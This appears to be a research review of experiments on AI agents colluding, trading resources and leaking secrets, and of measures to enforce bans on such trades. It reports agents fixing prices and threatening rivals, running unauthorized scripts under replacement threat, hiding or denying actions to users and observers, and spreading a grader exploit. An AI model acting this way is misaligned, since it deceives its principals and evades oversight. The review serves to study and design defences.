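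Some cartels lasted. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes one in which Opus 4.8 accepted an invitation to join, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It often threatened agents that lowered their prices. It warned one such agent that it and a partner had far larger reserves and would outlast that agent in a price war. Cartels that can't enforce their agreements in court use threats like these, and no one had taught Opus 4.8 to do so for this game.

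Opus 5 also tried a form of side payment. It began selling stock wholesale and, according to TechFeed, offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Fable 5 had planned something similar a month earlier, to make a rival depend on it for supplies. Both plans used control over cheap stock as leverage over competitors.

### Do agents behave this way because it is only a test?

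Many of these agents knew or suspected that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered presenting a pricing agreement as "market stabilization". It also thought about not paying a refund because the customers were simulated. Opus 4.8 considered whether anyone would report it for colluding, decided that the simulation's rules allowed collusion, and went ahead.

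This awareness may make agents collude more, because they think nobody will get hurt, or it may make them collude less. Opus 4.8 once turned down a deal because it was "probably against the rules", and Andon thinks its good behavior came from fear of the consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had given ethical reasons for its refusals. An agent that behaves well only when it expects a penalty will probably be less reliable when it believes nobody is checking.

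Andon also noticed that Fable 5 would lie and collude but would not commit insurance fraud, even when the company tried to get it to. Andon tentatively suggests that the model avoids behaviour that is easily detected and gives less weight to how much harm it does. If that is right, the model would be less likely to obey a ban on proxy use, which is hard to detect because it leaves an accurate log. But one model's behaviour in a few simulations is weak evidence for such a general claim.

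Other tests of the same model can give a different impression. According to TechFeed, Anthropic reported when it released Opus 5 that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Five days later, Andon published the results with the 11 broken truces. Anthropic's figure came from standard audits, while Andon gave the model rivals and a year to make money. Both results can be true, and a designer should probably give more weight to the test that more closely resembles the job the model will do.

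A more serious objection than awareness is that the designers of all the market experiments so far told agents to make as much money as possible. The double-auction prompt even added that another system would handle risk checks. An agent that fixes prices under these instructions is pursuing its assigned goal by a means its designers didn't mention. Riemer and colleagues answer a related complaint, that small closed markets exaggerate collusion, by pointing out that real markets often have stable competitors and predictable demand, which make collusion easier. Real markets can also have more firms, changing costs and new entrants, which make it harder, so the experiments could either overstate or understate collusion. But companies do tell agents to make money, and agents with fixed allowances could also meet their goals more fully with someone else's units, so the objection weakens the evidence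 about the models' character more than the evidence about the risk.

### Secret channels between cooperating agents

Agents that share a principal are already supposed to help each other, so their collusion takes a different form. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents joint tasks such as assigning software jobs, scheduling meetings and transferring hospital patients. They then opened a secret channel between two members and compared the results with those of groups that had only a public channel.

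The study measured the agents' actions and messages separately. The measure for actions was how much more each agent could have earned by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. The two agents with the secret channel had an advantage if they missed out on less than the other agents did. A language model scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

Of the 19 models tested, 11 gained an advantage from the secret channel without being told to collude, and only two had message scores that rose by a point or more. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, both counts rose to 15.

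The unprompted result is weaker than it looks. If a secret channel made no difference, about half of the models would still gain a small advantage by chance, and 11 or more of the 19 would do so about a third of the time. When the models were told to collude, 15 gained one, and chance alone would produce a count that high only about 1 per cent of the time. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. In their example of an unprompted message, one agent tells another which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, which is ordinary teamwork.

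The researchers also found what they call "collusion on paper", where agents use their messages to plan collusion but often don't act on the plan. The plan may be badly coordinated, or the agents may lack the power to carry it out. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared supplies generally succeeded. Pairs of ordinary departments often failed because they had fewer useful actions. An investigator would therefore have needed both the messages and the results to tell which agents had tried to collude and which had succeeded.

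In the software task, colluding agents also tried presenting an action as a favour to others and asking for something in return. This helped some groups but sometimes backfired. In the worst case, it nearly tripled the gap between the colluders' reward and the best they could have earned, because they all chose the same attractive job.

### From fixing prices to sharing compute

These experiments suggest that agents built on many current models could quickly find a side contract. Agents proposed terms within a round or two, offered each other turns and discounts to reach agreement, and threatened those who broke it. They were much worse at keeping agreements than at making them, but a deal to trade compute is easier to keep than a cartel.

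A cartel needs every member to keep its prices up every day, but each can gain at any moment by selling a little more cheaply, and one firm that stays out can ruin it for the others. When B runs a job for A in return for immediate payment, only two agents have to agree, and either can cheat only during the exchange. Broken truces are a better guide to favour trading, where B has to trust A for a week or more. Opus 5 concealed a breach from its partner for that long, so an agent like it would be a poor choice for B.

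In another respect, a ban on sharing compute is easier to enforce than a ban on price fixing. Firms can match prices by looking at them, so removing the private channel may not stop them. A and B can't trade unless each can learn that A is short of compute and B has some to spare, and a public price list doesn't contain this information. In another Anthropic experiment, agents with no means of coordinating had to get jobs through a shared system with limited capacity. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic suggests that a forum where the agents could agree on rules might have prevented this. However, it would also have given them somewhere to arrange trades.

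Hardly any of these experiments included a ban, which is the main limit on what they can show about a ban on transfers. Opus 4.8 justified its cartel partly by saying that the simulation's rules did not forbid one. The double-auction researchers left explicit prohibitions for future work. Riemer and colleagues told a small model not to collude, but its behavior became too erratic to show whether it was disobeying. GPT-5.4 responded better to the same instructions, which suggests that a clear rule can have some effect on a capable model, even when following it reduces the model's profit.

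## Do AI agents give away what they were told to keep?

In November 2026 Grant Fleming of AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, tested something close to a forbidden exchange. Coding agents had instructions to keep an access token secret, and other agents offered them help in exchange for it. (An access token is a code that works like a password, not the unit of text that designers use to measure allowances.) Most agents kept the secret, but a few models gave it away often. Fleming ran the test for the AI Alignment Foundation at a two-day hackathon, and the results are preliminary.

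### A token in return for a solution

The agents had to repair a faulty pricing service. The Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал explains in *Исследование показало, как ИИ-агенты раскрывают секреты под давлением других ботов* that they could use a forum where 24 other bots had the solution. To get it, an agent first had to hand over its token and run an installation script, so an agent that agreed traded a credential for code.

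Agents posted the token in 15 per cent of 181 runs on this forum (about 27 runs), compared with 2 per cent of 43 runs on an ordinary help forum (one run). If the type of forum made no difference, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would occur by chance only about 1.5 per cent of the time.

That calculation treats all runs as alike, but the models differed greatly. One gave up the token in 68 per cent of its runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol never did in 50. If the models that leaked most made up a larger share of the runs on the forum that demanded the token, that would explain part of the gap. Even a model with no leaks in 50 runs could have a true leak rate of up to about 6 per cent.

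If an agent asks ten others, and each has an independent 15 per cent chance of agreeing, there is about an 80 per cent chance that at least one will agree. An agent that knew which models the others ran on would need fewer attempts. According to 24 Канал, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, which cost less than many leading models, accounted for a large share of the leaks. A designer who mixes cheap and expensive models in one fleet should therefore focus more on the model most likely to leak than on the average.

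The agents were more willing to run the installation script. They did so in 24 per cent of runs on the forum that set conditions and in none on the ordinary forum. Some agents also learned that this was their last attempt and that another model would replace them if they failed. Of these, 34 per cent ran the script, compared with 19 per cent of the others. Udinmwen (2026), in *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, calls this a doubling, but the rate was about 1.8 times as high.

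Few of the agents told the user what they had done without being asked. Of the 43 that gave away the token, eight did. (The 43 must include runs outside the main comparison, which had only about 28 leaks.) Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 did, though 109 admitted it when asked directly.

An agent that posts its secret token can still use it, whereas B loses a unit of its compute allowance each time it runs a job for A. But a leaked token could harm B's principal far more than a lost unit would. The test therefore doesn't show whether agents would be more or less willing to share an allowance than a secret.

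### Joining a secret alliance

Two agents can break a ban together only if both are willing. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, studied this decision in four-player games. They offered one agent a secret tool, which it could refuse without penalty. If it accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. One tool was a private message channel, and the other gave the pair strategy hints. In the standard offer, they told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players.

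Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1's explanations often described the tool as unfair but gave the strategic advantage as the reason for accepting it. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time, and both accepted the same tools when a neutral description left out the unfairness and the hostile language. Zeng and Rudzicz then tested four newer models and found that wording mattered for them too.

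| Model | Channel, "unfair" offer | Channel, neutral offer | Hints, "unfair" offer | Hints, neutral offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |

Each figure in the table comes from 50 or 100 offers. Claude Opus 5 always took the channel under the "unfair" description and never took the hints, while GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly the opposite. A designer who tested only one of the tools would have misjudged either model.

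Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused the offer when Zeng and Rudzicz removed only the word "unfair", or changed only its source so that it no longer came from the game's designer. It accepted only when they rewrote the whole description. This matters for a ban on transfers because A, not the designer, words the request to B. A has no reason to call the deal unfair and can describe it as sharing spare capacity.

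When the offer raised ethical concerns and warned of possible disqualification or loss of points, seven of the eight larger models refused both tools every time. The eighth, Mixtral-8×7B, still accepted the hints in about half of the offers. Three of the four small models still accepted offers between a third and two thirds of the time. These warnings are the closest the study comes to a stated ban, and the results suggest that capable models would often obey a ban that appeared alongside the offer. In practice, though, an agent may have read the ban much earlier, in a long list of instructions.

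The instruction to win also had a limited effect. When Zeng and Rudzicz stopped telling the agents to maximise survival and points, all eight freely available models answered as before. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 per cent, but it still accepted every offer of the channel.

Many alliances failed because the invited partner refused. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints but invited Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 97 per cent of cases. Claude always declined, so only 3 per cent of the offers produced an alliance. The rules allowed one invitation per offer, whereas an agent in a real fleet could invite another agent after a refusal.

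### What the alliances did

In the resource game, Cleanup, the four agents collected apples beside a river. Pollution built up in the river and stopped new apples from growing unless an agent cleaned the river. An agent could also freeze a neighbour for five steps. Zeng and Rudzicz compared average scores per game before and after two of the agents gained a secret tool.

| Tool | Members before | Members after | Outsiders before | Outsiders after |
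|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private channel | 6.79 | 5.87 | 5.54 | 0.32 |
| Strategic hints | 6.35 | 6.61 | 6.19 | 0.06 |

The outsiders lost almost everything, while the members' own scores did not change significantly. With two members and two outsiders, the alliance cut the group's total roughly in half, from about 25 apples a game to about 12 or 13. Zeng and Rudzicz do find that members' cumulative scores were higher than in games without the tools, but most of the gap between members and outsiders came from the outsiders' losses.

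In the other game, a bluffing card game called Liar's Bar, the private channel raised the members' average score from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. About 80 per cent of their secret messages revealed their cards, and 74 per cent included a promise not to challenge each other's bluffs. They kept these promises often enough that their rate of challenges fell from 98 to 31 per cent. Not challenging a partner is a favour that needs no payment, like the favours bidders exchange when they take turns at an auction.

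Zeng and Rudzicz tested play only on small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, although they offered the tools to much larger ones. The hints also told the pair what to do, including whom not to challenge, so the pair was partly following instructions. Larger models might collude more skilfully, or they might accept a tool and rarely use it. COLOSSEUM, the earlier study of secret channels, found that some agents planned to collude but didn't act on the plan.

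### Gifts and broken promises

Favour trading requires agents to remember how others have treated them and respond in kind. *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2025) tested this on three agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The sociologist George Homans described social life as a series of exchanges in which people repeat whatever has brought them rewards.

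Each agent received 15 units of its own resource per round. A single unit was worth 1, two different resources together were worth 4, and a set of all three was worth 9, so the agents had good reason to trade. In each round they negotiated, then simultaneously decided how much to hand over, and nothing forced them to keep their promises.

The agents began with small trades and made larger ones as they learned whom to trust. They accepted 70 per cent of proposals for a resource they were short of, but only 23 per cent when they had plenty of it. When an agent broke a promise, later exchanges with it fell by a third if the shortfall was small and by 97 per cent if it was large.

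Agents also broke more promises in the last of the ten rounds, which suggests they knew when the game would end. If so, they cooperated far longer than the theory of favour trading predicts when the end date is known. Shutting agents down on a fixed date might therefore do less to stop them trading favours than the theory predicts.

An agent that never traded would have finished with resources worth 195, while equal sharing would have given each agent 495. Agents told to seek mutual benefit averaged 343, and those told to look after themselves averaged 300. If these are totals after ten rounds, the first group obtained about half of the possible gain and the second about a third. The self-interested agents often delivered less than they had promised, but they still traded.

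The study is weaker evidence of spontaneous reciprocity than it appears, because the researchers built some reciprocity into the software. It kept a score of each agent's feelings towards the others, which rose after fair exchanges and fell after broken promises. An agent that stops trading with a cheat may therefore be responding to that score. The model is also old, and the rules allowed trade.

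In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a larger community of 25 agents running GPT-4o. Every day the agents chose a factory to work in, consumed a fixed amount of resources and died if they ran out. They could also give resources away, attack one another or send messages. When the researchers instructed agents to disregard benevolence, meaning concern for the welfare of people close to them, the population quickly collapsed. The community's survival changed abruptly when only about a quarter of the agents had this instruction.

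That finding covers cooperation of every kind, so we can't tell from it how much the gifts contributed. But it does point to a difficulty for designers, because the concern for others that may keep a group of agents working could also lead B to run A's job when the ban forbids it.

Agents told to keep something private can also become more likely to reveal it after persistent contact with other agents. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a month on a social network with thousands of agents. They found more privacy violations when agents faced social pressure over several turns than when they answered a single question. Outside the laboratory, agents in several 2026 incidents shared answers and login credentials across runs that were meant to be separate, according to Collusion Wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* and MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight*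 (2026).

### Why agents hand things over

An agent that gives away something it should keep may be striking a bargain, following its peers, trying to help whoever asks, or failing to see that a rule applies. The distinction matters to a designer because blocking side payments would stop only the bargains.

Fleming's results are fairly consistent with agents trading the token for help, since they rarely posted it unless other agents demanded it in return. They were also more likely to run the script when failure would lead to their replacement, as one would expect if they valued the help more. But the forum that offered a reward also asked for the token, while an ordinary help forum gave agents little occasion to post it. Some agents might therefore have given it to anyone who asked. Testing this would require a third forum, where the other agents asked for the token and offered nothing.

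Some evidence suggests that agents follow one another. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on mathematical problems. Some learned to cheat, and cheating suddenly spread through the group, although other agents tried to stop it. The agents that copied the cheats may have been deferring to the group or may just have learned a trick that worked. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that agents in one incident justified joining in by pointing out that their peers had already begun. It adds that the strength of this influence is unclear, because agents probably found the others only if they were already looking for a way to cheat.

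Developers train language models to be helpful, so an agent may do as another asks without considering what it will get in return. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that, in the same incident, some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments for the group. They may have been generous, but they could also have expected others to return the favour, since all the agents wanted the information that the experiments produced.

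Helpfulness alone doesn't explain the secret alliances. Zeng and Rudzicz offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B harmless tools, open to all players, under the same neutral wording. The two models accepted these in at most 37 per cent of cases, but accepted the secret tools in at least 49 per cent. The other large models accepted nearly everything, so the comparison can't rule out helpfulness as the explanation for them.

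The effect of neutral wording is the best evidence that agents can fail to recognise a forbidden or harmful act. Ignorance is a weak explanation for giving up the token in Fleming's test, because the agents were told directly to keep it secret. As 24 Канал describes it, that instruction did not mention installation scripts, and more agents ran the script than gave up the token. A rule against transferring credits leaves a similar gap if it doesn't mention running another agent's job.

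Asking the agents for their reasons may not settle the matter, because an agent that misreports what it did is unlikely to report its reasons reliably. Zeng and Rudzicz asked the four newer models whether they had accepted the secret tool. When the observer could see only the model's report, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied it, Claude Opus 5 never did, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did. Denials almost disappeared when the observer could check the record. Sonnet 5 often denied accepting fair tools as well, so its denials don't prove that it thought it had done something wrong.

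### An experiment that would separate the causes

A researcher could test the explanations together by giving agents A and B the allowances in the running example, stating a ban, and having A ask B to run a job. Each run would use a randomly chosen version of each of the following.

| What the researcher varies | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A offers something in return, or nothing | Bargain |
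| A mentions that other agents have already agreed, or doesn't | Deference to peers |
| A explains that its job is urgent, or gives no reason | Helpfulness |
| The ban names work done for another agent, or mentions only transfers | Failure to see that the rule applies |

These choices make 16 combinations, but every run provides evidence on all four explanations. The researcher would need about 1,370 runs per model, or 85 for each combination, to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 15 per cent rate of agreement from a 10 per cent one at the usual level of statistical significance. The researcher would need about four times as many runs to detect an equally large interaction, such as an offer that works 5 percentage points better when the ban is vague.

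B's allowance must also be worth something to it. If B gives away a unit that it can't use, the researcher learns little about how B weighs gains and losses. In the running example, B loses 2 by giving up a unit. A bargaining agent would refuse an offer worth 1 and accept one worth 3, whereas an agent that was only being helpful might accept both, or give the unit away for nothing. The agents should also have different principals, since B might otherwise reasonably think that A's job was part of its own.

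The researcher could show another copy of B's model the same rule and request, and ask whether running the job would break the rule. If the copy usually answered yes and B ran the job anyway, B probably hadn't misunderstood the ban.

Researchers don't appear to have tested whether agents will trade an allowance when they are clearly banned from doing so. Fleming's agents had a clear prohibition but no allowance to divide. Wang and colleagues gave their agents resources worth trading but let them trade freely. Zeng and Rudzicz called their tools unfair but didn't forbid them. A direct test should also record whose job each unit of the allowance was used for.

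## Which enforcement measures could work on AI agents?

The evidence on enforcing a ban on trading allowances comes from related problems, such as overspending, price fixing and agents that excuse each other from rules. A designer can meter the resource, limit groups instead of individual agents, make side contracts harder to keep, look for suspicious pairs of agents, or train agents to refuse. Most of these measures block only some of the ways around the ban.

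### Metering at the point of use

A meter at the point of use counts each unit as an agent consumes it, so a limit doesn't depend on the agent's restraint. Reid and colleagues recommend controlling shared resources this way, through prices, quotas or rationing. They doubt that voluntary limits would last, because an organisation whose agents held back would soon lose out to others. They also suggest automatic brakes that slow or pause the whole system when total use passes a threshold.

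Budget counts can go wrong even when agents aren't colluding. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 incidents in which agents overspent, including one that cost a user about $2,150. Overspending can happen when several helpers draw on one budget at once. For example, two helpers might each check that $5 remains and then each spend $5, for a total of $10. Khan wrote a budget in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject programs that copy a value or use it after handing it over. In a test of this problem, a carelessly written counter overspent in all 30 runs, while the Rust budget never did. A carefully written ordinary counter did just as well, so the main benefit of Khan's method is that it keeps programmers from making this mistake by accident.

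The method prevents agents from duplicating units but not from transferring them. Khan's software includes a function that merges two budgets, so a designer enforcing a ban would have to disable it for budgets with different owners. By default, the software reserves four to six times the actual cost of each call before making it, which could tie up most of a small allowance. Its spending guarantee excludes models that reason before answering, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the cap on output doesn't limit.

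*Agent Contracts* (2026) applies similar accounting to delegation. The budgets that an agent gives its helpers can't add up to more than its own, and no delegation broke this rule in the tests. But *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that the software checks the budget only between actions, so a single large call can exceed the limit before the software measures what it used.

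Metering can prevent direct transfers if agents can't lend their credentials, but it doesn't prevent B from running A's job unless the meter charges the agent that asked for the work. Reid and colleagues describe taint tracing, in which software tags data with its origin and keeps the tag attached as the data passes between agents. They suggest it for tracing attacks, but it could also help identify which agent asked for the work. In the earlier database example, A's 60 extra questions would be tagged as A's, so the meter could charge A for them.

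This would work best for questions that B passes on unchanged. After a language model has read fifty messages and written its own query, it is hard to tell which message the query came from. If the meter counted a query against A whenever B had read something from A, much of B's ordinary work would be counted against A.

### Limits on principals and groups

If A and B work for the same company, the designer can set a group limit, giving the company 20 units to divide as it likes. A and B then gain nothing by evading a ban on transfers, because the company could have moved the units openly. This makes side payments, favours and proxy use within the group harmless, and nobody has to read the agents' messages. A group limit can also cap the total. If 100 hours of processor time in one company's hands would be dangerous, the designer can give the company fewer than 100, however many agents it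 runs. A group limit is less useful when each agent needs its own ceiling or the designer wants to know which agent did what.

The company could still trade with other companies. But there are fewer companies than agents, and companies have money and contracts to lose, so the designer can impose penalties on them that A and B couldn't pay.

A developer can also evade a penalty on an agent by copying the banned agent, altering it by 1 per cent and entering it as a new one. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) discusses this problem. If the limits and penalties apply to the principal, the designer doesn't have to decide how much an agent must change to count as a new one.

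However, one principal may pretend to be several. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, an average of about 88 agents each. An equal allowance for every agent would have favoured the people who created the most agents.

*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) analyses the incentive to create false identities. In its example, a reward of 10 is split equally among all identities, the other participants have three identities between them, and each identity costs 0.1 to create. A participant makes 2.4 after costs with one identity and 3.8 with two. Profit peaks at 6.8 with 14 identities. A second identity raises the participant's share of the reward from 2.5 to 4, so each identity would have to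 cost at least 1.5 to make the second unprofitable.

An allowance that renews makes false identities more valuable. If each new identity receives 10 units a day and its owner values them at 9 each, the owner recovers a registration fee of 1,000 in 12 days. A designer therefore needs either a recurring charge or a check that the same person can't easily pass twice. Reid and colleagues suggest tying each agent to a verified principal and allowing each person only one basic credential, though they warn that checks based on official documents, phone numbers or bank cards are hard to scale. Nobody can make every agent on the open internet carry such a credential, but a company can refuse to serve agents without one.

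Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also study rules that reduce the total reward as more identities appear. If identities are free, everyone gets an equal share and the designer doesn't know how many participants are genuine, each new identity must cut everyone's share by at least half. Otherwise, an agent could get more by using two identities instead of one. With ten honest agents, each would receive 1/512 of what a single agent would have had, and 98 per cent of the resource would go unused. Even quite expensive identity checks would usually be better than wasting that much.

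### Changing partners

Favour trading depends on agents meeting again, so in theory a designer can stop it by changing their partners often enough. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested the effect of replacing an agent after collusion had formed.

In Cahyono's experiment, two agents repeatedly checked each other's work on short programs. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the logs were at least 2,000 characters long and the agents could exchange only short messages, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject everything. But agents got 10 points for each verdict that matched the real quality of the work, so approving the work usually earned them points. Cahyono counted an episode as collusion if both agents approved.

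For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 pairs of agents at the point where they had colluded twice, then continued each pair's history with one thing changed. The table shows how often the pairs colluded in the next three to five episodes.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
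| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Replacing one agent with a fresh copy ended the collusion if the reward had also stopped, because the newcomer always followed the rule. But the agent that stayed still approved unverified work in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, newcomers learned to approve too. With two of the models, collusion returned faster than it formed between two fresh agents. Even when the newcomer ran on a different model, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

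The runs with a continuing reward are the better guide to trade in compute, because A and any partner can both gain from a trade as long as A's job is urgent and the partner has units to spare. The earlier formula for changing partners also leaves out habits that an agent keeps from one partner to the next.

Once the reward had stopped, erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion in every pair. Erasing only their messages, private notes or reasons for past verdicts failed to end it in eight of the nine combinations of model and memory type. A designer may therefore have to erase the agents' entire memories, including what they had learned about their work.

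Removing the cause of the collusion worked better. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs, former colluders approved only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. The equivalent for compute is to give agents enough to do their work. The experiment may exaggerate how persistently agents would break a more reasonable ban, because its rule made useful approval impossible. It also used only one type of task, and Cahyono selected pairs that had already colluded.

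### Mixing models

Varied AI agents might find it harder to collude than identical ones. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using a pricing game played mostly by agents based on DeepSeek-R1. Two agents that aimed for long-term profit charged 22 per cent more than competing sellers would. When the researchers paired a larger model with a smaller one, the two still charged 21 per cent more, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices.

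Other differences mattered more. The excess fell to 10 per cent when one of the agents cared only about immediate profit, and to between 2 and 8 per cent when a language model faced a much simpler type of learning program. Adding sellers eventually helped, as three sellers charged 36 per cent too much but five charged only 3 per cent.

Mixing different kinds of agents is less promising as a way to stop them from trading allowances. Firms that fix prices have to act alike, whereas A and B trade because one is short of compute and the other has some to spare. A fleet with more varied work would probably contain more such pairs. Mixing long-lived and short-lived agents might still discourage favours that are returned later, but it would not stop A from giving B something in return immediately.

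### Rewards for reporting

A designer can also give each agent reason to fear that its partners will report it. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which each agent pays a deposit when it joins. An agent that reports a collusive group before the group does any damage keeps its own deposit and receives the other members' deposits. The reporter must also put down a second deposit of the same size, which it loses if the system's manager rejects the report.

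Suppose A and B trade ten units and share the gain of 70 equally. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, the designer would need a joint fine of 1,400 to deter them. But if either agent can collect more than 35 by reporting the other, neither can safely agree to the deal, so a deposit of just over 35 each could be enough. That assumes they trade only once and the designer believes a true report. If they expect to make the same deal every week and value each week's gain at 99 per cent of the previous week's, the deals are worth 3,500 to each agent, and each deposit must be larger than that.

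Liu and colleagues tested deposits on simulated agents that earned 100 for each task. In the runs where the models' answers were least random, all the agents colluded without a deposit. Gemini agents stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek agents at 2,000. When the answers were more random, eliminating nearly all collusion took a deposit of 3,000 to 4,000, or the pay for 30 to 40 tasks.

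The reward and the reporter's anonymity both reduced collusion. Removing the reward raised collusion by GPT from 53 to 67 per cent at a deposit of 500, and removing anonymity raised collusion by DeepSeek from 63 to 85 per cent at a deposit of 1,000. In a demonstration with real robots, one arm offered to share its profits with a robot car if the car blocked a rival arm. The car then invited both arms to bid for its help. Under the reporting scheme, the agents avoided such deals and some set out to report others.

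The scheme depends on the manager being able to tell true reports from false ones. Under its rewards, an agent gains from falsely accusing one other agent if the manager accepts more than half of such reports, and from falsely accusing four if the manager accepts more than a fifth. Liu and colleagues assume that the manager can check a report by watching what the accused agents do next. Proxy use may be easier to check than most collusion, because B can show the manager the message in which A asked for help, and the manager can compare the questions in it with B's log. The system would need to sign messages so that B couldn't invent one.

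Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect rewards. If the reward is smaller than the fine, a pair that does this loses money. Reporting is also less useful when one principal runs both agents, since that principal would both pay the fine and receive the reward.

Some agents report cheating without being rewarded for it. In a Google DeepMind test described in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026), 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to prove 71 mathematical statements. The instructions forbade cheating, but only the automatic grader enforced this. The agents had solved 37 of the problems honestly when one of them found a flaw in the grader. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the other 34.

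According to Clark, 9 per cent of the agents cheated readily, and another 5 per cent joined in after hesitating. 24 per cent refused to cheat and acted against it, for example by filing a report or warning others, and 62 per cent never noticed. Nearly two thirds of the agents that knew about the cheating therefore opposed it. They failed to stop it because nobody read the reports during the run, and the agents couldn't remove false proofs or penalise the cheats themselves.

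This was a single run, and the honest agents had a reason to complain, because each problem a cheat claimed was no longer available to them. A private trade may have no witnesses except A and B, who both gain from it. Unrewarded reporting is therefore likely to work better against a practice that spreads through a fleet than against one pair trading in private.

### Making performance impossible to prove

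When people voted in public, a candidate who bought a vote could check that the voter had kept the bargain. Under a secret ballot, the voter can take the money and vote for someone else, so the vote is hardly worth buying. A designer can use the same principle to discourage transfers between AI agents when the paying agent can't verify that it got what it paid for.

Suppose A pays B to leave a queue so that A's job will run sooner. If the queue is public, A can wait until B has left before paying. If A sees only its own waiting time, which also depends on fifty other agents, it can't tell whether B left. B's best option is then to take the money and stay, so A has no reason to pay. B also can't rely on A to return the favour later, because A doesn't know whether it owes B anything.

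Idowu and colleagues suggest several ways to limit what agents can verify. Agents could submit sealed bids, receive delayed totals instead of details about each other, or meet under changing names. Keppo and colleagues provide some evidence that this could help. When one seller had less access to its rival's past prices, prices fell from 22 to 7 per cent above the competitive level.

The principle is much less useful against proxy use. If B runs a query for A, A receives the answer and often needs no other proof that B did the work. But some work is harder to check. If B reports the best of eight settings for a model, A may not know whether B spent ten hours testing them or guessed. A would then have less reason to give B anything in return for such help unless it trusted B.

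Hiding information also makes honest work harder, since an agent that can't see the queue can't choose a quiet time to run its job.

### Suspicious pairs

Two agents' records can each look normal alone but suspicious together. In the database example, B might use all 100 of its queries on days when A runs out, and only 40 on other days. Searching for such joint patterns could reveal trades made in return for money, favours or anything else, because the search relies on how agents use the resource and doesn't require finding what they exchanged for it.

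Idowu and colleagues describe how regulators already search for collusion in electricity markets and public contracts by looking for signs such as prices that move together or firms that take turns winning. Some of these methods remain useful when only some bidders collude, and some developed in one country have worked in others. Reid and colleagues recommend similar monitoring for agents. When agents belong to different organisations, each may hold only part of the evidence, so the organisations would have to agree in advance to share it.

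Searching for colluding pairs produces many false alarms. A fleet of 100 agents contains 4,950 pairs. Suppose ten of them are trading, and a test detects 80 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent pairs. It will flag eight guilty pairs and about 49 innocent ones, so only about one flag in seven will be correct. That is accurate enough to decide which agents to audit, but not which to punish. If audits raised the chance of detecting a ten-unit deal from 5 to 50 per cent, the fine needed to deter it would fall from 1,400 to 140.

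Agents can also behave alike without coordinating, because they run on the same model or respond to the same events. Idowu and colleagues point out that in new uses of AI, nobody may know what normal behaviour looks like. A designer could get a baseline by running the agents for a while without letting them communicate, though some might then be unable to do their jobs.

Two agents that coordinate may be doing something useful, such as working on the same urgent release. Idowu and colleagues warn that penalizing all coordination could stop agents from cooperating when they should. To tell useful coordination from harmful coordination, an auditor needs to know what each principal asked its agent to do, as well as what the agent did.

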